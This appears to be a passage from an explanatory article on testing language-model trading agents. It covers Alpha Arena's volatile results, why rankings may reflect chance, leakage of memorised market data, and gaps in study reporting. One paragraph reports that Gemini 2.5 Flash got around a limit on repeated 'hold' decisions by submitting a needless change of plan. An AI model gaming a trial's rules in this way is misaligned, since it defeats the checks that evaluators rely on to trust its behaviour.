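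The models could borrow to take larger positions, which made their results highly volatile. In an example from Nof1, Claude's account was worth $12,296 and held positions worth about $91,000, or 7.4 times as much. If positions averaged four times an account's value and the coins' daily returns had a standard deviation of 3%, the account's returns would have a standard deviation of 12% over a day and about 48% over 16 days (12% × √16).

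The gap between the highest and lowest of six independent normal draws averages 2.53 standard deviations. If logarithmic returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.48, the best of six equally skilled traders would typically finish with about e^(2.53 × 0.48) ≈ 3.4 times as much money as the worst. In Alpha Arena, the ratio was 3.0.

This estimate treats the accounts as independent, but they traded the same coins. With a correlation of 0.5 between accounts, the typical ratio falls to 2.4, and equally skilled traders would produce a ratio of 3.0 or more about one time in five. The ranking could therefore easily be due to chance. The average loss of 30% is also weak evidence of bad trading, since one unfavourable fortnight could have hurt several accounts at once.

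Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading with the same coins and similar borrowing. Midway through the contest, the leading model had more than doubled its money, but about 10% of the random traders did as well. If the six accounts are independent, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck is 47%. Ross found that by the end, none of the models looked better than random.

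A second contest, Season 1.5, had a different winner. According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, a new version of Grok gained 12% on average and made money in all four of the season's competitions, with GPT-5.1 second. Earlier versions of both models had finished at the bottom of the first season. The new versions may be better traders, but the season lasted only two weeks, so four profitable competitions are much weaker evidence of that than four profitable years would be.

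The models' habits are easier to measure than their profits, because each contest contains thousands of decisions. Nof1 found in early trials that the models traded so often that fees dominated their results. ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes several later contests in which most models also lost money and traded too much, and in which models given identical instructions made very different decisions.

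A model trading in a live market can still game the other rules of a trial. In one trial, Nof1 limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to three "hold" decisions in a row. The model's reasoning included complaints about the limit, and it submitted a needless change of plan before going back to holding.

### What each safeguard misses

Researchers can combine several safeguards, since each one leaves a different gap.

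| Safeguard | What it can miss |
| --- | --- |
| Test only after the knowledge cutoff | The record is short, and updates to the model may add newer text |
| Remove names and dates | Prices and economic data can identify the period |
| Alter the inputs | An agent can pass by reacting to noise |
| Retrieve only news dated before each decision | Dates can be wrong, and the model still has its own memory |
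| Report all costs and every trial | Full reporting doesn't remove recall |
| Test on many independent periods | Most of them fall before the cutoff |

Darmanin and Vella removed names and dates from the news, but their model also received prices, interest rates and a volatility index. A fall of about a third in US shares within five weeks would be enough to identify early 2020. Removing names also hides facts that an analyst could legitimately use, such as what a company sells, so a drop in returns after masking is not all due to lost recall.

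*Agentic Trading* points out that a news timestamp often records when an article was published, which may be earlier than when a trading system could have received it. Publishers also revise some financial reports after release, so a backtest that uses the final version gives the agent corrections that no trader had on the original date.

Li, Kim and colleagues found that FinMem's commission ratio was five to nine times FinAgent's, so leaving out trading costs would hide one of FinMem's main weaknesses. The number of trials also matters, because the statistical corrections for choosing the best backtest depend on it, and each revised prompt for a language-model trader is another trial.

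*Agentic Trading* checked how often 80 studies of trading systems reported such details:

| Detail reported | Studies found up to 9 March 2026 (19) | Studies found later (61) | All (80) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test period separated by time | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Trading costs | 1 | 46 | 47 |
| How the set of assets was chosen | 1 | 47 | 48 |
| How orders were carried out | 11 | 36 | 47 |

The survey warns against reading these counts as evidence of an enormous improvement in reporting, because it searched different databases for the two groups and checked the earlier group more thoroughly. The counts also don't show how many studies reported all four details, which could be anywhere from none to 37 (at most one of the earlier studies and 36 of the later ones). A test period can come after an agent's own training data but before the language model's cutoff, so a study can meet the first standard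 and still reward recall.

### Plentiful old data or scarce new data

Suppose a trading model has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and its recall of old market data adds another 0.5 when it is tested on that data. A 20-year backtest would have an expected t-statistic of about 4.5, compared with 2.2 without recall. Adding more old data makes the inflated estimate look more certain. Six months of new data would remove the effect of recall, but the expected t-statistic would be only 0.35.

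Running many copies of a model at once doesn't add independent test periods, because every copy trades in the same market. ForkLog reported that Nof1 planned to test several prompts and variations of each model in parallel. This would show how much the results depend on wording, which matters because Nof1 found that some models misread prices listed from newest to oldest, even with explicit notes.

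Researchers can collect more market data from after a model's training cutoff by keeping an older model unchanged. By October 2026, a model with a cutoff of October 2023 can be tested on three years of such data. But if its true Sharpe ratio is 0.5, its expected t-statistic over those years is only about 0.9, and the result may not apply to newer models.

Li, Kim and colleagues suggest controlling the language model's training data. For example, a model trained only on text from before 2010 could be tested on the following years without having memorised them. Researchers could then use old prices for testing again, but they would have to train a separate model for each cutoff and keep out any later text.

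The cleanest rewards for reinforcement learning come from waiting for real outcomes, as FutureWorld does. These rewards arrive only as fast as events happen, and a later model's training data may include reports of those events before anyone tests the model on them.
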